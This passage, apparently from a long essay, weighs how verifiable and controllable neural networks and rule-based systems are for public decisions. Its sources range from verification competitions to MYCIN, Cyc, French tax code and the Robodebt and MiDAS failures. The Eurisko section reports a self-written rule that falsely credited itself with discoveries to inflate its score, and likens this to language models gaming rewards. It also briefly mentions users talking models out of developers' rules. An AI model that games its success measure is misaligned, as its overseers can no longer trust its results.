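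Edits can also change too little. A model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits and found that the editing methods often failed to produce such consequences. Stating the new fact in the model's instructions worked best. If parliament raised the amount for each child, an edited model might quote the new amount but still refuse families based on the old one.

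### The argument that networks are easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are much more optimistic. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* calls networks white boxes because developers can read and overwrite every weight, and because the gradient shows how to adjust each weight to make a chosen output more likely. Nobody can do this with a human brain, and developers can also test a network in millions of situations, restore it exactly to its earlier state and try something else.

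A network can be changed faster and more uniformly than an institution. If 2,000 caseworkers are too strict with single people, their office has to write guidance, train staff and wait, and some caseworkers will carry on as before. If a network made the decisions instead, the office could replace it overnight, and the same new version would decide every case the next morning.

The essay drew many replies, including Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), and part of the disagreement was about what "white box" means. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but points to a "huge gap" between having them and understanding them. Another difficulty is that a gradient needs a measurable target. The gradient shows how to reduce the error on the examples provided, but many networks can fit those examples and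 still differ in how they treat people outside them.

Belrose and Pope are right that networks are easy to adjust. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, 6,000 examples were enough to change a model's behaviour across many subjects. But a public authority usually needs to change one pattern of decisions, leave the others alone and know beforehand which people the change will affect. Access to the gradient doesn't let it do this. Belrose and Pope also count users who talk a model out of its developer's rules as another group controlling the model. That is a reasonable use of "control", but it won't reassure an authority that has to make sure its own rules prevail.

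### Proving a property for every input

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The simplest method for a network, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit can take.

Suppose the benefit office wants proof that its network grants the benefit to every household of three to five people with an income of up to €1,300. Income x, in thousands of euros, then lies between 0 and 1.3, and household size n between 3 and 5.

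1. In unit A, −1.2x lies between −1.56 and 0, and 0.5n between 1.5 and 2.5. Adding the constant 0.4 gives a total between 0.34 and 2.9. The total is always positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged.
2. In unit B, 0.9x lies between 0 and 1.17, and −0.1n between −0.5 and −0.3. Subtracting 0.7 gives a total between −1.2 and 0.17, which the ReLU turns into a value between 0 and 0.17.
3. The score is 1.5A − 1.1B − 0.1. It is lowest when A is as low and B as high as possible, so it is at least 1.5 × 0.34 − 1.1 × 0.17 − 0.1 = 0.223.

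The score is always above zero, so the network grants all these claims. This short calculation covers about 390,000 cases if incomes are counted to the nearest cent. If a property is false, a verifier can show this with a single counterexample. For example, the property that everyone living alone on less than €800 receives the benefit is false, because a person living alone on €750 has a score of −0.1.

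Interval bounds can be too cautious. For example, another network has the units C = max(0, x) and D = max(0, x − 1), where x is income in thousands of euros, and its score is C − D + 0.1. For incomes from zero to €2,000, C lies between 0 and 2 and D between 0 and 1, so the calculated minimum score is 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. The true minimum is 0.1. The calculated minimum is too low because it combines the C of someone with no income with the D of someone with an income of €2,000.

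Splitting the range at €1,000 solves this. Below €1,000, C is at least 0 and D is 0. Above €1,000, C is at least 1 and D is at most 1. The minimum is 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof. The best current verifiers combine tighter bounds with many such splits, a strategy called branch and bound.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU unit is either on or off. Once each unit's state is known, only weighted sums remain, which standard software handles easily. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that verification is difficult because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. With 300 units it can reach 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits.

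In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU network satisfies a given property is NP-complete. Building a logic puzzle into a network shows why. Let a, b and c be statements that are either true (1) or false (0). The condition "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. The unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 then and 0 otherwise.

A network can have one such unit for each condition and add up their outputs. Because inputs can also be fractions, the network adds x − max(0, 2x − 1) to the total for each fact x. This term is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The total is therefore zero only when the inputs are a combination of true and false facts that meets every condition. Proving that the total is always above zero means proving that no such combination exists.

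This puzzle is called 3-SAT. A method that solved every 3-SAT puzzle quickly would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier. Rule-based systems have no advantage here in principle, because people could write the same conditions as rules.

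Katz and colleagues' verifier, also called Reluplex, considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They tested it on networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. There are 45 of these networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

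### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

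| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Proving the ACAS Xu properties could once take days, but many of those proofs now take about two seconds. The sentence classifiers have 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, and verifiers had only 20 seconds for each problem. A network that scored tax returns on 30 figures could be a similar size, so a tax authority could realistically have the network's properties checked.

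Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. VGG16 is very large, but its properties are narrow claims that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture won't change the picture's label. The transformers are much smaller but harder to verify, because attention involves more complicated calculations than ReLU units do. Language models also use attention, but no network in the table comes close to one that could read a parole file. Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion weights, is more than 400,000 times as large as the largest transformer in the table.

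The sentence classifiers don't fill this gap. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that receives them. It shows that this network gives the same label to every point in a box. The box contains the altered versions of a sentence that researchers generated, but another paraphrase could fall outside it.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to reduce its accuracy. One such network in the competition classified 83.5% of images correctly, and verifiers could prove that it would still classify 66.0% correctly if each pixel's value changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

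Verifiers are programs too, and can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check. Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real computer may round a score just above zero to one just below it. An authority can reduce this risk by requiring a small margin.

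### Networks with a guarantee built in

Designers can also build a network so that a property holds however it is trained. One useful property for benefits is monotonicity, which here means the score never falls as income falls. An applicant whose income drops by €50 a month should not lose the benefit as a result.

The benefit office's network happens to have this property. When income falls, the term −1.2x rises, so A cannot fall. The term 0.9x falls, so B cannot rise. The score adds 1.5A and subtracts 1.1B, so it cannot fall. This holds for every income and household size and depends only on the signs of the weights. The signs of the other weights likewise ensure that an extra person in the household never lowers the score.

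Ordinary training can destroy such a guarantee. If the supervisor repeated the training step on the family of three eight times, the weight from household size to unit B would change from −0.1 to about +0.01. An extra person in the household could then lower some scores. A designer can prevent this by keeping the weight from rising above zero during training, so that the property survives every later update without a new proof.

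Fixed signs limit what a network can learn, so researchers have developed more flexible designs. Deep lattice networks, described in 2017 by You and colleagues at Google, include small tables that estimate values between their entries. Training keeps the entries in the required order. Without such a design, monotonicity is far from certain. In the 2026 competition, verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 properties in a new set called "monotonic ACAS Xu". ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system, and the best turn need not change steadily in one direction, so the counterexamples aren't necessarily faults.

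A guarantee also doesn't prevent errors outside the property it covers. The benefit network is monotonic, but its limit for people living alone is too low.

### Why nobody can prove that a system "decides fairly"

A verifier can only check a property that is stated mathematically. "Two applicants who differ only in age receive the same decision" is precise enough, but checking it requires comparing two runs of the same network. The competition's standard format could not express such a comparison directly until a new version appeared in 2026.

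Such a proof may still miss the problem. A network that never receives an applicant's nationality automatically has this property for nationality, even if the address acts as a substitute. Proofs also concern the numbers in the file, so they don't protect against an income that somebody mistyped.

Fairness between groups is harder to state, because reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose a tax office's network flags returns for audit, and serious errors are twice as common in one group as in another:

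| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 100 | 100 |
| Returns with serious errors | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged returns | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged returns with serious errors | 30 | 15 |
| Correct returns that the network flags | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, and the network catches 75% of serious errors in both. But an honest taxpayer in Group 1 is more than twice as likely to be audited as one in Group 2.

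This follows from arithmetic that Chouldechova set out in 2017. If p is the share of returns with errors, q the share of flags that are right and r the share of errors that the network catches, then

share of correct returns flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × r

When errors are more common in one group of taxpayers than in another, three measures can't all be equal across the groups: the share of errors the network catches, the share of its flags that are right, and the share of correct returns it wrongly flags. The only exceptions are a network that catches no errors and one whose flags are all right. Better training can't remove this conflict, and neither can replacing the network with written rules. Legislators or the authority have to decide which of the three measures should be equal, and the office can then check that measure using data about real taxpayers.

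## Were expert systems transparent and easy to change?

Written rules might still be easier to read and correct than a network. Expert systems are the best test of this. Researchers and companies built them from the 1970s onwards to reproduce specialists' judgement. Some grew to thousands of rules, and several builders described candidly what went wrong.

### How MYCIN chose antibiotics

A group at Stanford University developed MYCIN during the 1970s to advise doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains how it worked backwards from a question. Every consultation began with a goal rule, which told the program to find the best drugs if some organism required treatment. To check that condition, MYCIN looked for rules that could settle it:

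1. Does an organism require treatment? One rule said yes if the organism was causing significant disease.
2. Is the organism significant? Another rule said it probably was if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
3. Where did the sample come from? No rule could work this out, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

MYCIN checked a rule's conditions in order. If one failed, it dropped the rule and never asked the questions that the later conditions needed.

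Most rules gave evidence for a conclusion without proving it, so each carried a certainty factor between −1 and 1. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, MYCIN combined them as

X + Y × (1 − X)

Factors of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. If one factor was positive and the other negative, the formula was

(X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

A further rule with a factor of −0.5 would therefore reduce 0.76 to 0.26/0.5 = 0.52.

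This arithmetic could affect a conclusion as much as the rules did. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), describes an earlier version that subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the certainty to 0.999, but one opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then reduced it to 0.199. MYCIN disregarded anything below 0.2, so a single opposing rule could cancel the effect of all the supporting ones. The later formula gives more than 0.99 for the same rules, so the builders had reversed the conclusion without editing any of them.

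The way an expert divided up the rules also changed the result. Suppose any of three findings suggests a particular organism, with a factor of 0.4. A patient with all three findings gets 0.4 if the expert writes this as one rule, but 0.784 if the expert writes a separate rule for each finding, although the two versions are logically equivalent.

Even a single factor was hard to interpret, because most of them combined how likely a conclusion was with how harmful it would be to miss it. One rule suggested treating patients with burns for the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. Its factor was higher than the organism's frequency alone would justify, because the infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who read the number could not tell how much of it came from the likelihood and how much from the danger.

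### What MYCIN could explain, and how well it prescribed

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a dialogue in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. In reply to WHY, it lists what it has already established about the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen, then gives the rule it is trying to apply. Under that rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY produces the next rule up the chain, which uses the family to identify the organism.

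The doctor could also type HOW and the number of a fact to ask where it came from. For the fact about oxygen, MYCIN named the rule that established it. For the staining result, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These explanations were faithful because the program assembled them from a record of the rules it had used. No method for explaining a large network can do this routinely.

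MYCIN also prescribed well. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient actually received, and the others came from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written any of them.

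| Prescriber | Prescriptions rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Best of five faculty specialists | 62.5% |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases. Even so, the result shows that several hundred readable rules could match specialists on a narrow task. No one knows whether the rules would have helped on a hospital ward. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, the group intended to test MYCIN on wards but never did, and it stopped work on the infectious-disease rules in 1978.

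### What the rules left out

William Clancey, a member of the group, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He expected this to be fairly simple because the program could already explain its reasoning. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), he describes his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student.

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this. A doctor has to know the reason to judge when to break the rule, for example when the infection could kill the child and discoloured teeth may be the lesser harm. The example had bothered Clancey for years, and in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) he recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why the rule was so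 difficult to understand.

The rules also hid MYCIN's strategy. One applied if the patient had meningitis, only circumstantial evidence was available, the meningitis was bacterial, the patient was over 17 and the patient was an alcoholic. MYCIN checked these conditions in order, so it established the general type of disease before considering particular bacteria, although the order makes no logical difference. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule indicated these different purposes.

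MYCIN tried competing rules in order of their rule numbers, which had no medical meaning. A student who wondered why the program had considered one diagnosis before another might be looking for a medical reason that didn't exist.

These gaps made the rules hard to change. Clancey reports that people other than the original authors had difficulty modifying them. When he reorganised the rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the original authors to work out what each condition was for. NEOMYCIN kept the diagnostic strategy separate from the medical facts, so some of MYCIN's opacity came from putting both into the same kind of rule.

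The benefit office's rules have the same gap, since they don't record why each extra person adds €300. The office can fill this gap more easily than MYCIN's builders could, because the figure usually comes from a statute or regulation, but its programmers have to record which one.

### How clear rules interact

Suppose the benefit office adds two exceptions for people living alone:

- Rule 3: IF the applicant is a pensioner, THEN the limit is €1,000.
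- Rule 4: IF the applicant lives in subsidised housing, THEN the limit is €700.

Both rules are clear, but a pensioner in subsidised housing with an income of €850 satisfies both, and neither determines which takes precedence. If the engine keeps the first limit it finds, the pensioner receives the benefit if Rule 3 runs first but not if Rule 4 does.

Other things being equal, many engines settle such cases by choosing the rule with more conditions, because a specific rule is usually an exception to a general one. Now suppose a programmer adds a check to Rule 4 so that it applies only if the applicant has signed the form. Rule 4 then has two conditions and Rule 3 has one, so Rule 4 wins. The programmer meant only to add a paperwork requirement, but has also lowered the limit for every pensioner in subsidised housing who signs the form.

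To be sure of catching such cases, the office would have to consider every combination of conditions. With n yes-or-no conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for three conditions but more than a billion for thirty.

*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked rules in this way as part of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. In one example, the developers had just added one rule and deleted another. The checker listed the eight combinations of the three conditions that determined the dose of one drug. Two rules gave different doses in the same situation, two others duplicated each other, and two of the eight combinations had no rule.

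Such a table doesn't show which of these are mistakes, so an expert still has to check each warning. Some combinations can't occur, such as a pregnant man, and two rules that seem to conflict may be harmless if one is a default that applies only when all others fail. The developers could keep the tables short because they only needed to compare rules about the same quantity in the same setting, and in ONCOCIN a handful of conditions usually determined each quantity. Rules that use one another's conclusions are harder to separate.

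### XCON: 6,200 rules that kept changing

The manufacturer Digital Equipment checked customers' computer orders with a program, first called R1 and later XCON, whose rule base was more than ten times the size of MYCIN's. *The Formative Years*, by John McDermott, who wrote the original program, says that it worked out which parts an order lacked and drew diagrams showing how about 90 components fitted together. Digital's factories used it regularly from January 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, an undated page of university course notes, says that it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy by 1986, and puts the savings at about $25 million a year.

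*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming steadily harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, and wrote XCON's successor in it. Digital probably would not have replaced the language of a program that worked and saved it money unless upkeep had become very expensive.

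Digital kept releasing new products, and a network would have needed retraining for them too, so the amount of change isn't in itself a criticism of rules. A tax authority is in a similar position, since parliament changes the law every year. The stronger criticism is that changes became harder as the rule base grew. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs could in principle interact. Most of those pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to know which ones interact.

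### Cyc: rules for common sense

Douglas Lenat began a much larger project, Cyc, in 1984. It was meant to contain the common knowledge that people rely on without stating, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat estimated in 1986 that this would take at least 250,000 rules. In a 2025 essay on the project's history, Yuxi Liu estimated that after 40 years Cyc had about 30 million rules and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Liu found no evidence that it had achieved the general intelligence Lenat hoped for.

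Cyc did have practical uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, for instance, it helped medical researchers turn questions about groups of patients into database searches. In 2023 Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc, unlike language models, could show each step of its reasoning and where each premise came from. Outsiders have found it difficult to judge such claims because the company behind Cyc kept most of the system private. This secrecy would have been just as much of an obstacle if the system had been small.

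Cyc's size also made it hard to understand. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 30 million rules would need about 40 working years to read them once. Cyc's builders also divided its knowledge into separate contexts that may contradict each other. For example, Dracula can be a vampire in the context of fiction, while vampires don't exist in another context. Because a general reasoning method was too slow, the builders added more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs. A reader therefore had to know which context applied and which programs would run to predict what Cyc would conclude from a rule.

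The textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), recounts an early failure of Cyc, which had been given a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a sensible rule that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and the razor as a single thing while he was shaving, so it asked whether he was still a person during that time. The builders could find the fault because they could read Cyc's reasoning, but someone checking the rules one at a time would probably not have foreseen it.

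### Eurisko: a rule that took credit for others' work

Before Cyc, Lenat had written Eurisko, a program whose rules could create and modify other rules. It gave each rule a score for its worth and used the higher-scoring rules more often. In a 1983 article Lenat described a new rule, H59, that quickly reached 999, almost the highest possible score. At first he couldn't see why. He then found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so the scoring system rewarded it even though it had contributed nothing.

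Lenat found this hard to prevent because the rules could modify any part of the program, including any safeguard against the trick. He eventually put a small part of the code where no rule could change it.

Eurisko wrote H59 itself, so the case is weak evidence about rules that officials write by hand. But it shows that a system built from readable rules can exploit its measure of success, much as language models sometimes take shortcuts to earn a reward. Once Lenat had a reason to look, he could read H59 and see exactly what it did. Nobody has an equally direct way to find such a trick in a network's weights.

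### The French income tax program

A large rule-based program still calculates income tax for nearly 40 million French households. The tax authority, the DGFiP, writes the program in M, a language it designed in 1990. It published the M code in 2016. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko, describes their attempt to make the program work outside the DGFiP.

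A citizen could not calculate the right tax from the published rules alone. Some provisions require the authority to calculate a household's tax several times under different assumptions, for example to cap the value of a tax break. M had no good way to express this, so programmers had added code in another language, C. For security reasons, the DGFiP did not publish that code. M also had its own arithmetic for boxes that a taxpayer leaves empty, and outsiders had no complete definition of it.

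Merigoux and his co-authors reconstructed the missing parts and wrote a precise definition of the language. They then built Mlang, a new compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and checked its results against the DGFiP's private test cases. The authority had been finding the old system increasingly hard to maintain as the law changed and experienced staff left, and it decided to move to Mlang.

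In this case, a rule-based system used to decide a very common public matter had become opaque and hard to change, partly because the authority withheld some of the code and partly because M no longer suited the law. But a small team was able to recover exactly what the program did, which researchers cannot yet do for any network of comparable usefulness.

### Writing the law as code

Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Protzenko took the idea further with Catala, a programming language for statutes, also published in 2021. A lawyer and a programmer work through the law together and put each piece of code below the article it implements. A reader who asks why a rule exists can then see the provision behind it, which supplies much of what Clancey found missing.

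Catala also follows the way in which lawyers draft. A statute typically states a general rule and gives the exceptions later, sometimes in a different chapter. In Catala, a programmer can write the benefit office's limit as a base case with two exceptions, one for pensioners and one for people in subsidised housing. The language then treats each applicant as follows:

- If no exception applies, it uses the base case.
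- If one exception applies, it uses that exception.
- If both apply and the programmer has given neither priority, it reports an error.

The pensioner on €850 would therefore trigger an error message instead of a silent refusal. A lawyer would have to determine which exception takes precedence under the law. If the law has no rule for this, the office has found a gap in it.

When the researchers wrote the French rules on family benefits in Catala, they found an error in the official implementation. They also proved mathematically that a central step of Catala's compiler, which turns exceptions into ordinary code, preserves the program's meaning.

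### What can be proved about rules?

Developers of expert systems began checking rule bases automatically in the 1980s. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program that looked for conflicting, redundant and missing rules, for rules that depend on one another in a circle, and for conditions that nothing could satisfy. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* formally defines such anomalies so that a program can find them from the form of the rules alone, without any information about their subject. These checks therefore can't detect a rule that is wrong but consistent with all the others.

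Formal verification can also prove more specific properties. Proving that the benefit office's network grants every claim from a household of three to five people with up to €1,300 took three steps of interval arithmetic. Proving the same for the original two rules takes one line, because the lowest limit for such a household is €1,400. After the office adds Rules 3 and 4, it might want proof that every pensioner living alone on less than €1,000 receives the benefit. A verifier would find a counterexample, the pensioner in subsidised housing.

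Catala's tools can use such a verifier to try to prove, before the program decides any cases, that exceptions never clash and that at least one rule covers each case. In 2024, Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux worked on the narrower problem of ambiguous dates. If a statute refers to the date one month after 31 January, for example, it could mean the last day of February or 1 March. They developed a method that proves, for many calculations, that the choice between such dates cannot affect the result, and gives a warning where it might.

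In the worst case, proving a property of a rule-based system is no easier than proving one of a neural network, but rules have two advantages in practice. Tax and benefit rules mostly compare and add amounts, which verification tools handle well. The quantities in the rules also have meanings, so an official can use the program's variables to state a property such as "no pensioner on less than €1,000 is refused". It is much harder to state a useful property of a language model that reads a claimant's letters.

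Neither kind of proof can establish that the code is based on a correct reading of the law. If a lawyer misreads an exception, a verified compiler will reproduce the misreading in every case.

### What remains of the case for rules

Supporters of rules reply that, however large the system, people can still read every rule, trace every decision, change one rule at a time and repeat any run exactly. MYCIN's builders had similar aims. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes the rules as pieces of knowledge that people could use, understand or modify independently, though it also says that in hindsight the system was inflexible in many ways.

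The claim that an expert system's conclusions can be traced holds up best. MYCIN could list the rules behind any conclusion, and a benefit office with thousands of rules could list those behind a refusal. The list might be too long for the claimant to follow, as the EU's Court of Justice warned about step-by-step descriptions, but a lawyer could check each step against the statute. If the office used a neural network, it would first have to show that its explanation matched how the network had reached the decision.

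Exact repetition is a weaker argument, because most networks with fixed weights offer it too.

A programmer can edit one rule and leave the text of all the others alone, whereas a training step can change every weight in a network. But editing one rule can affect more than one decision, as the signature check on Rule 4 shows. Programmers can at least find out how far the effects of an edit could extend. CHECK produced a chart of which rules depended on which. If the office changes the limit for pensioners, programmers can use such a chart to list every other rule that uses the limit, directly or indirectly, and rule out the rest. In a tangled rule base the list may be long, and the staff who could have said which entries matter may have left. Nobody can normally draw up a comparable list for a network, because every decision may use every weight.

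## What happened when governments decided by fixed rules?

Written rules let an authority trace each decision and check it against the law, but in Australia and several American states, authorities made that check only after fixed rules had wrongly cut or reclaimed the benefits of a great many people.

### Robodebt: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Australian benefits for students and job-seekers depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the federal government looked for overpayments with a partly automated process that became known as Robodebt. It took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the period of employment, and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the person did not explain the difference, the government treated the average as their real income and demanded money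 back.

Suppose a casual worker has the same employer all year but gets shifts only in the first 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, and claims a benefit for the other 13. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
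| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$500 − A$450 = A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Supposed debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

This worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim these benefits because their earnings vary.

The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes the case of Deanna Amato, who earned A$24,811 from one café in the 2011–12 tax year and began studying partway through it. The department divided her earnings by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight. On that basis it demanded A$2,924.28 plus a penalty of A$291.10. It wrote to an address she had left in 2014, and then took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. When it obtained her payslips in 2019, it calculated that it had overpaid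 her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$482.83 in another.

Officials took part in this decision. A compliance officer telephoned Amato on two consecutive days, got no answer, and set the debt 53 minutes after the second call. Under the department's instructions, officers could not rely on the income she had originally reported unless they could verify it in a conversation with her. After she complained, another officer carried out a quality check, found that the calculation started a fortnight too early, and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42, but kept the average.

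Amato went to court in June 2019. The government conceded that November, and the court declared the demand invalid because the decision-maker had no information that could show she owed a debt. According to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, the court called the conclusion that she owed one "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

The most careful figures come from the judgment approving the final settlement of the class action that followed, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It found that the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives a higher count of more than 440,000 people, and the Prime Minister of Australia's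 *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000.

Compensating people took far longer than the court case. The government paid about A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. In 2025 it agreed to add A$475 million, which the court approved in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of individually assessed payments, more than 13 years after government lawyers first questioned income averaging in late 2014.

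### MiDAS: silence as proof of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a US$47 million system called MiDAS to find fraudulent claims. Until August 2015, the system could accuse people of fraud without any human involvement.

MiDAS also spread a claimant's total income for a quarter evenly over every week, according to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in a lawsuit over the system. Someone who earned US$1,300 a week for six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned US$600 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the seven for which they had truthfully reported no income.

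If the program found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and applied a logic tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no tests, to the response. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. Claimants whose letters were lost were therefore treated the same as those who deliberately lied.

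Some claimants never had a chance to see what they had supposedly done. Northern Express (2025) describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but the employer reported her actual pay for each week, and MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. She learned the details only at the end of an 18-month dispute.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong, nearly 21,000 cases. This figure is the share of fraud accusations that were false, although journalists often call it an error rate, and it doesn't show how often MiDAS handled ordinary claims correctly. In a 2018 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Robert Charette reported that a wider review had found 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings to be wrong. The share was lower, but still 44%, among another 22,589 findings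 in which staff had played some part.

Bad data made the rules' results worse. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate...*, a 2017 *Detroit Free Press* investigation reprinted by Government Technology, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted records when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS also couldn't read some documents staff had scanned into another system. One man had told the agency that he had quit his job, but MiDAS accused him of hiding something. At the hearing, an agency representative confirmed that his report was on file. If a rule treats a missing answer as fraud, any fault that loses answers will produce accusations.

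Judges hearing individual appeals began blaming the new system in writing in April 2014, about 16 months before the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings. The agency's director ordered the stop after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. In November 2015, federal officials formally found that automatic fraud findings broke federal regulations. It took until January 2024 for a court to approve US$20 million in compensation for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

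### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then introduced an algorithm that used about 60 answers from a questionnaire to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. A change to one answer could move someone into a different group and cut their care by many hours a week. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

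Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the lawsuit revealed two mistakes, which Colin Lecher described in *The Verge* in 2018. The company that installed the software had used a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few hours. A state court struck down the scheme in May 2018, more than two years after it began, because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The public might have found the errors earlier if the state had explained the algorithm at the start.

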